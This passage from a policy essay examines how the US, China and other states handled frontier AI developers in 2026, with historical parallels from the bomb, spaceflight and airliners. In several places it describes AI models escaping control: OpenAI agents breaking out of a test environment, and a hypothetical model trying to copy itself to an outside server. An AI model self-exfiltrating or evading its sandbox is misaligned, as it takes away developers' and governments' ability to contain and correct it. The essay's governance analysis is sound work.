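The argument about competing with China prevailed on 21 May but did not prevent the suspension on 12 June. Trump's two decisions about the order concerned a general rule that might slow every American company, while Lutnick was dealing with one powerful model that he thought enemies could use. An official who sees AI as a race can oppose the general rule and support the suspension, since both positions protect the American lead. Fortune (2026) reports that when Mythos 5 partly returned, Commerce spokesman Benno Kass described the two weeks' work as ensuring that America "remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

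The risk of theft and misuse comes from the wrong people getting hold of a model, so the natural remedy is to restrict access, which doesn't require making the model weaker. An official who fears what Chinese intelligence could do with Mythos has good reason to want the United States to have a model at least as powerful, and to have it first.

That spring, shortly before CAISI signed its testing agreements, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and other companies agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI on classified systems. The government could therefore still use a model that was withheld from the public.

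Restrictions can slow development indirectly. A company that cannot sell its best model has less money to develop the next one. Lutnick's order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in their work. Gillibrand's group warned that uncertainty might lead developers to "divert resources away from frontier work". Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that AI had advanced so quickly partly because laboratories kept overtaking one another's models, and that a queue for government approval would weaken that competition. But officials did not seek these effects, and eighteen days is too short to show how large they might become.

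### Was any of this about loss of control?

Washington took none of these actions in response to evidence that a model was escaping its developer's control. CAISI's agreements covered security and misuse, Trump's order was about measuring hacking ability, and Lutnick was worried about foreign spies. OpenAI's agents did break out of their test environment, but that was in July, after the June restrictions had ended or OpenAI had agreed to them.

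Gillibrand's letter mentioned that breach, and the senators supported action against "risks posed by misalignment in the models themselves". They also asked about standards for restricting development, a step that officials had not taken in June. But most of their questions were about access to finished models.

The tools could still help with loss of control. Government testers who receive a model without safeguards may notice that it deceives them, even if they were looking for something else. A rule written for hackers may also cover a model that hacks without instructions, because both need the same skill.

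The tools are inadequate for a case like the California company's. Its chief executive could ask the government whether her unfinished model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director would decide based on how well the model hacks, and would consider its attempt to copy itself only as evidence of that ability. If the model qualified, she could get help choosing its first users, but the order provides no procedure for deciding whether to continue training it. Officials might also become more eager to see the model finished once they learned how capable it was.

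Export law would fit her case better than it fitted Fable's. If the model had managed to copy itself to a server abroad, its weights would have left the country, which is much closer to an ordinary export than a chatbot's answer. Officials could then demand stronger security at her data centre, as they demanded a stronger classifier from Anthropic, and she could install it while the training run continued.

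## How do China and other states treat their own developers?

A company in Hangzhou that found the warning sign that alarmed the California company would face a government that has more ways to intervene and is less restrained by courts. Officials in Beijing influence which chips private AI companies buy, what their chatbots may say and, reportedly, whether their researchers may travel. They are not publicly known to have ordered a developer to keep training a model that it considered dangerous.

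### How Beijing steers private companies

China sets the direction of AI development through national plans, which local officials and state banks treat as a guide to where money should go. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that the country's 2017 AI plan and its newer AI Plus Initiative are meant to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research and government services. AI Plus, which the State Council published in August 2025, sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

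Much of that money comes through state funds. According to Chan, robots and other AI that acts in the physical world are a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Some state investors also want a voice in management. In 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. As with the American government's golden share in US Steel, the rights attached to the stake matter more than its size.

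The Communist Party also has organisations inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever at least three party members work, and Chinese company law obliges firms to support their activities. A party committee lets officials communicate directly with staff and managers, but there is little public evidence that these committees decide when a private laboratory trains a model.

Guidance on chips has had more visible effects. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still saw "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 chip (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should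 involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry.

That effort has made progress. Chan reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90 per cent of the market before 2023. He compares the government's chip programme to the Manhattan Project, a comparison Americans more often use for AGI.

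Travel limits are harder to document. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that two founders of Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots, could not leave China while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Beijing blocked the sale the following month.

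A founder who wanted to halt development would have to consider that officials can restrict his access to chips, his funding and his travel. With these powers, they have little need for a law ordering him to continue.

### DeepSeek and the Huawei chips

DeepSeek became China's best-known developer when it released its R1 model in January 2025. That August the Financial Times reported that, after the release, officials had encouraged the company to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, the less demanding job of running a finished model. The successor missed the May release that observers had expected.

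The newspaper cited three unnamed people for the official encouragement and one for the claim that the chips were the main cause of the delay. It also reported that preparing the data had taken longer than expected. Two months earlier, The Information had reported that the model was late because DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with its performance. Both accounts could be true, since failed training runs may produce a disappointing model. But DeepSeek had never announced a release date, so outsiders were measuring the delay against an earlier press report.

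"Encouraged" is also vague and could mean anything from a polite suggestion to a threat. DeepSeek evidently felt able to return to Nvidia when the alternative failed. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that the company had trained its next model on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the US export ban. The official had a reason to publicise a breach of American rules, but if the claim is true, the pressure to use Huawei's chips for training did not last or did not work.

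The case is therefore decent evidence that Beijing pressures its champions, but weak evidence of how much time DeepSeek lost. It also shows that state pressure isn't always pressure to go faster. Officials apparently accepted a delay in order to depend less on an American supplier, which makes sense if they expect the contest to last for decades. If they had wanted above all to win a race to AGI, they would have let their best laboratory use the best chips it could get.

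### What Beijing holds back

China also restricts its developers more formally than the United States does. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A February 2024 technical standard for the assessment requires a model to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 test questions, and to refuse at least 95 per cent of a second set that it should not answer.

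Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, but the Chinese government did not let the company open it to everyone until the end of August. That five-month delay was long for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, and it came while the government was calling AI a national priority.

The first category in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. A model could pass by avoiding politically sensitive content and still deceive its developers. The 2023 rules also exempt research and development that does not serve the public, so the Hangzhou company could keep training a model that had tried to copy itself. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, notes that the reviews also do not cover changes a company makes after release.

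A governance framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025 lists loss of control among the risks of AI, but it does not bind companies. A year later, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

China's leaders could act quickly if a model frightened them. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share listing of Ant Group, then expected to be the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. They spent much of the next two years restraining the country's biggest internet companies, at enormous cost to shareholders. A government willing to restrain its champions to protect financial stability and political control might well do the same over a dangerous AI model, if someone told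 it about the danger. The founder in Hangzhou might hesitate to report a danger, because he could not be sure whether officials would close his laboratory or take it over.

### Does Beijing want superintelligence?

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to improve many industries and services, and that they are running "several different AI races" in efficiency, adoption and robotics. He disagrees with the assumption, common among American officials who oppose a halt, that China is trying to build AGI first.

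Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much in a year as Alibaba.

But a country that cannot buy enough chips would spend less and emphasise efficiency whatever its leaders wanted. Chan attributes China's approach partly to limits on computing power and capital and partly to policy. The spending gap therefore does not show how much Beijing would invest in a race to AGI if it had enough chips and capital.

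Some official statements suggest otherwise. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the next month the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. Either meaning is plausible, because the Politburo's statement came four months after ChatGPT became famous.

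Company leaders are clearer about their aims. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference that AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate aim was artificial superintelligence. Wu was also promoting a cloud business that sells computing power. Chan treats such companies as exceptions to the industry's general focus.

In a 2025 study of AI in Wuhan, William Hannas and colleagues at CSET questioned the distinction between AGI and practical use. They argued that China may reach general intelligence by putting AI into factories, streets and public services, where it can learn from the physical world. On this view, the adoption targets in AI Plus could be steps towards AGI. The argument depends on the disputed idea that language models alone will not lead to AGI.

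The evidence so far favours Chan's account of what Beijing is doing now. AI Plus has measurable targets for adoption and none for AGI, and the reported treatment of DeepSeek would be odd for a government racing to superintelligence. This is weaker evidence about the future. China's leaders could change course as their supply of chips grows. Even if they don't, a developer such as DeepSeek could pursue AGI for its own reasons while the state supports it for economic ones.

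### How China heard the calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that frontier laboratories in several countries should be able to slow down or pause together, subject to verification. Five researchers at a Fudan University centre in Shanghai criticised the idea in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They pointed out that the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing three days before the proposal and released two powerful new models five days after it.

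This is a reason to doubt Anthropic's motives, but the proposal could be sound whatever the company hoped to gain. The researchers' technical objections matter more. They argued that a company can train a model unseen in a private data centre, whereas inspectors can see a missile silo. They also argued that developers would have built several new generations of models by the time governments had negotiated a pause, and that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups would escape any agreement. The last objection is weaker for a pause that covers only frontier models, because very few of those groups have enough chips to train one.

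"No state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities," they wrote. American opponents of a pause say the same about China. In a trust game, these beliefs are enough to keep both sides from pausing.

Some of the distrust was specific to Anthropic. The Fudan researchers noted that the company's two red lines on military use mainly protect Americans, and cited a report that it had sent engineers to help the National Security Agency plan offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official reading the proposal would see a supplier to American intelligence asking China's laboratories to stop. The same centre had been more hopeful about governments in May, after Trump's visit to Beijing, when it described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as "promising" (Fudan University, 2026).

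The official response to Dario Amodei's September essay was similar. Amodei called for cooperation with China on pacing, but also for continued limits on its chip access. The state-run Global Times called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and that all parties should work together.

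As the Los Angeles Times reports his remarks, Guo did not object to slowing down in principle, but he did not offer to slow Chinese developers. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would naturally wonder what cooperation on frontier safety looks like while the United States restricts China's computing power. The chip limits give Amodei's plan its best chance in Washington because they preserve the American lead, but they also make the plan look like containment to Beijing.

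Xi Jinping's proposals favour institutions that China helps to shape. In July he unveiled the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Hajdari lists Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among its 29 founding members and notes that no major Western democracy joined. Xi used the occasion to promote open-source AI. A pause would be especially hard to reconcile with that policy, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

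### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Trump's visit in May, he and Xi first agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade negotiations, took charge of the dialogue. They held a first session during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After Xi visited the White House that week, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

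*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements together. They are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House used Trump's term, "Super Intelligence", and claimed that the leaders had agreed on it. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The two sides' accounts of what followed in November overlap much less.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
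|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent expected it on 10 November | Not in Xinhua's report of the November meeting |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump claimed agreement on 20 November | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent claimed agreement on 20 November | No written statement after the meeting mentions it |

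Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" but offered no specifics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains only a general appeal from Xi for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xi had used almost the same words in September. He and Trump may have meant the same thing, or Trump may have described a polite remark as an agreement.

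The military pledge is more concrete, but it rests on a CNBC interview in which Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement included the pledge. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published the agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

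The incident channel could help after an accident. If AI agents at an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will answer on each side. A model's failed attempt to copy itself during a private test might not count.

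Nothing the United States or China has published would let either country confirm that a laboratory in the other had stopped training, which is the kind of evidence they most need to trust each other. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods concerns finished models before release. He later insisted on CNBC that American laboratories keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

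Trade negotiators have authority and meet often, but putting them in charge also means that either side could suspend the AI talks to retaliate in an unrelated dispute. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip restrictions that week, and that the trade truce was due to expire in January. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported from Taiwan that the next AI session was set for 27 November.

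Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Chan as saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to allow such talks, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right about the leeway, the talks are most vulnerable when the lead is small, which is also when they would matter most.

### Mistral and the European Union

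France's champion is Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The state investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in the company, and the French armed forces have signed an agreement to use its models.

The French government also argued for lighter rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that the European Union's AI Act use codes of conduct instead of binding duties for makers of general-purpose models. Mistral had lobbied for this with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become its adviser and a shareholder. The effort succeeded only in part, because the final law kept binding duties. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined more than 40 other business leaders in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act.

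The EU has since postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028. The EU delayed them partly because it worried about European competitiveness and partly because the technical standards companies needed for compliance were missing.

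The delay barely changes the obligations of a developer with a dangerous model. Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. It therefore has a clearer legal basis for holding back a release than any official in Washington, although the power applies to models on the European market and would not obviously stop a training run inside a laboratory.

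### A contest in South Korea and a family business in the Gulf

South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build a national AI model and gave them chips, data and help with hiring. The target was a model that performs at least 95 per cent as well as leading foreign ones. The science ministry reviews the teams about every six months and drops the weakest. In January 2026 it dropped two, including one from Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used a component from Alibaba.

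This contest would penalise a halt, though no official designed it to prevent one. A team that paused for two months before a review might lose its chips to a rival that had kept going. The ministry could easily remove the penalty by pausing the review deadline for any team that reports a warning sign. South Korea's AI law, which took effect that same month, requires safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but the government promised at least a year without fines.

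In the United Arab Emirates, the national AI champion, G42, is hard to separate from the state. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the president. An engineer who wanted G42 to stop its work would in effect be asking the government to stop it. But G42 runs on American chips that it cannot import without US government approval, so the United States could slow its work even if its chairman would not.

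### Does being behind make a state push harder?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that trails has the stronger motive to race. The behavior of states that actually trail fits this poorly. France has campaigned to win customers for its champion and against some of the rules the company faces. South Korea rewards speed but aims only to come close to the leaders. China reportedly let its best laboratory lose time for the sake of domestic chips.

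One reason is that most countries behind the leaders cannot win. If France pressed Mistral to ignore a warning sign, Mistral would still have a fraction of the computing power of OpenAI or Google, and France would have accepted a risk only to do slightly better in third or fourth place. A government in that position gains more from a reliable supplier that no foreign president can cut off.

China is the exception because its developers are close enough to American ones for government pressure to matter. Chan estimates that their best models are several months or more behind. A Chinese laboratory is therefore likely to develop a model with a dangerous ability after an American one has, and could learn from the American experience if anyone shared it. But Hajdari reports that, according to observers, many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training. They could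 reach the same ability with weaker precautions, and if they published the model for download, neither government could withdraw it.

Beijing's support for its developers can also defeat a California company's halt on AI development, even if no Chinese model ever takes the lead. An American official who wants the company to continue can cite China's $138 billion fund and its drive for domestic chips, without having to prove that anyone in Beijing is trying to build superintelligence.

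## What did governments do in earlier technology races?

Long before AI, governments had to decide whether to continue with a powerful technology after a warning. The United States continued with the atomic bomb in 1944 and the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and the Soviet Union continued with the spacecraft Soyuz 1 in 1967. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and a supersonic airliner in 1971. Britain grounded its Comet jet airliner in 1954, let it fly again and then grounded it for good. In each case it helps to ask what the warning was, who knew of it, who continued or stopped, and whether the rival was ahead or was racing at all.

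### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project, as The New York Review of Books recounts. This evidence called into question the reason for the American project, rather than the safety of the weapon.

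According to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they made little effort to tell their American colleagues. American planners had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target by that May. Makhijani later interviewed several of the project's scientists and found that they had not known this. The project's commander, General Leslie Groves, tried to limit what the scientists heard so that they would keep working, his biographer Stan Norris writes in a reader's comment about the Alsos findings on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012).

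Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, did hear, and asked to leave. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published 40 years later, he says security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. When he asked other scientists why they had stayed, most said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers.

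Rotblat's account may oversimplify why he left. According to Wellerstein, Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown thinks he was partly pushed out, because the British wanted to simplify a quarrel with Groves by removing foreigners from their team. Rotblat also warned that he had left out personal matters that might be important. His family was trapped in Poland, for example. Even if Brown is right, the secrecy mattered, because Rotblat's departure could not start a debate if nobody knew the reason for it.

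By then officials had other reasons to finish the bomb. One was the war with Japan, which was not a technology race. Another was the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. In May 1945 James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told a meeting of senior advisers that the country should push ahead as fast as possible with nuclear research and production to make sure it stayed ahead, while trying to improve relations with Moscow. Everyone present generally agreed, according to minutes quoted in *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989). The race thus continued against a new rival, the Soviet Union, whose bomb programme was still small.

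### The hydrogen bomb and the advisers who opposed it

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and several American scientists and politicians called for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb in reply. A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones. Its power has no natural limit because designers can keep adding cheap fuel.

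The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers about building a hydrogen bomb. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of success within five years at better than even. None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to link American restraint to a pledge by other nations.

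The committee recognized that Moscow might go ahead, but argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building theirs and that the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that existing instruments would probably detect a test, so a pledge could work even without inspectors.

The commissioners were less united. Their memorandum to President Harry Truman, printed with a letter from their chairman, Lilienthal (1949), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, shows that three opposed development at that time. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. Dean warned that publicly renouncing the bomb would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly in this field".

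Another commissioner, Henry Smyth, argued that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. His point applies to most halts. A government that waits can start later, though it loses some time. Once it has gone ahead, it cannot easily disband a new laboratory or undo a rival's knowledge that a weapon works.

Truman asked a committee of three to advise him on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal opposed it, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson wanted it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson was undecided. Johnson sent the president the military chiefs' favourable recommendation without going through the other two, according to Oxford University Press. Truman had already made up his mind when all three met him on 31 January 1950. He asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" and the meeting lasted seven minutes.

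Truman publicly described the decision as no great change. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950) directed the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons" until nations agreed on international control. Such an agreement was unlikely soon. Gordon Arneson, an official who had worked on the negotiations, said in an oral history for the Truman Library that the Soviet Union would accept nothing that opened its territory to inspectors. He recalled that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later explained that inspection would have revealed how weak the country was.

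Truman did not know whether the Soviet Union was racing to build a hydrogen bomb. In a directive issued the same day, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, he called a Soviet atomic capability "probable" but a hydrogen bomb only "possible". *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a 1975 article by the physicist Herbert York, who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, concludes that both countries started high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. The United States exploded a device equal to ten million tons of TNT in November 1952. The Soviet test of August 1953 was far smaller and used a more limited design, and a true Soviet hydrogen bomb followed in November 1955.

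York then asked what would have happened if Truman had followed his advisers and Moscow had gone ahead anyway. In the worst case he thought plausible, the Soviets would still have tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1955, and the Americans, alerted by the smaller Soviet test of 1953, would have had their own between September 1955 and April 1956. He thought the Soviets would most likely have taken until 1957 or 1958, because without an American test they would not have known that a much better design existed or had its fallout to analyse. Either way, he thought, the United States would have had enough atomic bombs to protect itself, including one with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT.

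York's reasoning is careful, but no one can test it. It also does not show that restraint would have stopped the Soviet programme. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief would have seen an American halt as a trick or stupidity. York and Sakharov can both be right, since the United States could probably have waited safely even though the Soviet Union was racing.

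Leading opponents of the hydrogen bomb had changed their positions before, which weakened their influence regardless of the merits of their case. Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945 and supported it again from 1947. When they objected in October 1949, the president could wonder how long their objection would last. Continuing to object was also risky. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the bomb was part of the case against him.

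### Soyuz 1 and the 203 faults

On 23 April 1967 the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in the first crewed Soyuz spacecraft. He died the next day when his parachutes failed. In a popular version of the story, engineers had found 203 faults in the craft, and the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had described them in a memo that officials suppressed. In this version, Komarov knew he would die, and he cursed the people responsible as he fell.

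That version comes largely from *Starman*, a biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, which relied on a former KGB officer, Venyamin Russayev, for its account of the memo. American public radio spread the story in 2011. The space historian Asif Siddiqi then questioned Russayev's reliability and pointed to a transcript in a Russian archive in which Komarov seems calm during his last recorded exchanges. The memo is not known to survive, and the figure of 203 may be true but is too poorly supported to rely on.

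Siddiqi's history *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) describes three attempts to fly the Soviet Soyuz spacecraft without a crew. The first craft lost control in orbit and destroyed itself, the second was lost when its escape rocket fired on the launch pad, and the third came home with a hole burned in its heat shield. Engineers, cosmonauts and officials all knew this. General Nikolai Kamanin, who supervised the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he was not confident of success but saw no strong enough reason to object. The commission in charge approved the crewed launch.

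The Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut for two years, and its leaders wanted a success to celebrate. The surviving accounts describe this general pressure but do not show the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, ordering engineers to ignore a list of faults. Officials like Kamanin may not have needed an order to hold back their doubts, because everyone around them expected the launch to go ahead.

The investigators concluded that the main parachute had jammed in its container. None of the three test flights had failed this way, so repairing the known faults might not have saved Komarov. The failed tests were still a good reason to wait, because a craft that fails three times in different ways probably has other defects. A second Soyuz was due to follow with three men aboard, but controllers cancelled it because one of Komarov's solar panels had not opened. The second craft's parachute might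 well have jammed too.

The United States was ahead, having flown ten crewed Gemini missions in 1965 and 1966. But American crewed flights were suspended when Komarov took off, because a fire had killed three astronauts in an Apollo capsule that January. The Soviet Union had rushed to catch up during this pause, and then had to stop its own crewed flights for 18 months. The next American crew flew in October 1968, two weeks before the next Soviet one.

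### The Comet's ten weeks on the ground

Britain's de Havilland Comet entered service in May 1952 as the world's first jet airliner, years before any American company had one to sell. It was effectively a national champion, built by a private firm and flown by the state airline BOAC. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC grounded its Comets the next day.

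A committee of experts thought fire was the most likely cause. De Havilland made dozens of modifications to guard against fire and other possible causes. The Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, told the government that nobody had found the cause but that the changes covered every possible cause anyone had imagined. The minister of transport, Alan Lennox-Boyd, let the Comet return to service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness within four days.

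Government scientists at Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Metal fatigue had started a crack at the corner of an opening in the fuselage. In De Havilland's own fatigue test, a section of cabin had survived more than 15,000 cycles. But the company had earlier subjected that section to very high pressure, which strengthened the metal at the corners, so the test overstated how long the cabin would last.

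The official inquiry under Lord Cohen, which reported in 1955, blamed nobody for letting the Comet fly again. The officials' decision was arguably defensible given what they knew. They had not hidden the warning, and the airline had stopped flying the plane without being told to. But they ended the halt when they ran out of theories, before they knew the cause. The California company's two-month pause is slightly shorter than the Comet's ten weeks. If its engineers patch everything they can imagine and still don't know why the model tried to copy itself, they will be in the same position as the Air Registration Board in March 1954.

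Britain had a competitive reason to hurry, since every month the Comet was grounded gave American manufacturers time to catch up. Boeing's prototype jet flew in July 1954. A redesigned Comet opened the first transatlantic jet service in October 1958, about three weeks before Boeing's larger 707, which sold far better. But airlines have an unusually strong reason to stop flying a plane that may be unsafe, because passengers can refuse to board.

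### The airliner Congress would not pay for

President John F. Kennedy announced a program to build an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, the day after Pan American said it would take options on the Anglo-French Concorde. Boeing won the contract, and the government paid most of the development cost. Boeing had not built a complete aircraft by the time its rivals first flew, the Soviet Tu-144 in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969.

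Warnings about the supersonic airliner were public. In 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test how people would react to sonic booms, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. Economists doubted that the airliner would pay for itself. Early in 1971 scientists also warned that a large fleet might damage the ozone layer, though there was little evidence at the time.

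President Richard Nixon set up a committee in 1969 to review the American supersonic airliner project. Most of its members were critical, but he overruled them, saying he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport". A congressman, Henry Reuss, then published the committee's papers, and opponents in Congress cited the administration's own doubts in arguing against the project. In March 1971 the House voted by 215 to 204 to end the funding, and the Senate by 51 to 46. An attempt to revive the project failed in May.

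The United States was behind in the race to build a supersonic airliner when Congress gave it up in 1971, and quitting did the country little harm. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the Tu-144 made just 55 passenger flights. Members of Congress could not have been sure of that outcome, but they knew that the American aircraft would cost a great deal and annoy voters, and that the Boeing 747 was already in service. The result would have been reversed if a dozen House members had voted differently, so the case is weak evidence that the argument from foreign competition usually fails.

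### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States had been developing them since 1943 and had a stockpile ready for use. He ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited research to defence.

Accidents with chemical weapons made the subject controversial. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve agent, and in July 1969 a leak of nerve agent on Okinawa made more than 20 Americans ill. Congress and the press began asking about the whole programme. Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson warned specifically about germ weapons, arguing that they were cheap enough for any country to copy and that by perfecting them the United States would teach poorer enemies how to threaten it.

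Jonathan Tucker's history of Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), describes a review that started with Defense Secretary Melvin Laird. The military chiefs wanted to keep the weapons, but Laird did not. Field trials in the Pacific had suggested that germs could kill over large areas, but it was unclear when anyone would use them, because they acted slowly, depended on the wind and might infect the attacker's own side. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Nixon did not give up tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

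The Soviet Union was racing to develop biological weapons, though American intelligence knew little about it. It joined the treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the programme who moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon had ended the American programme. So although the United States did stop, its halt did nothing to build the trust that a trust game requires. Stopping did the country no obvious military harm, because its security had never depended on those weapons.

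### What separated the outcomes?

| Case | Warning | Who knew | Decision | State of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944 | Germany had no large bomb project | Senior officials, a few scientists | Go on | Not racing |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Advisers feared a weapon of genocide | A small circle with access to secrets | Go on | Racing, roughly level |
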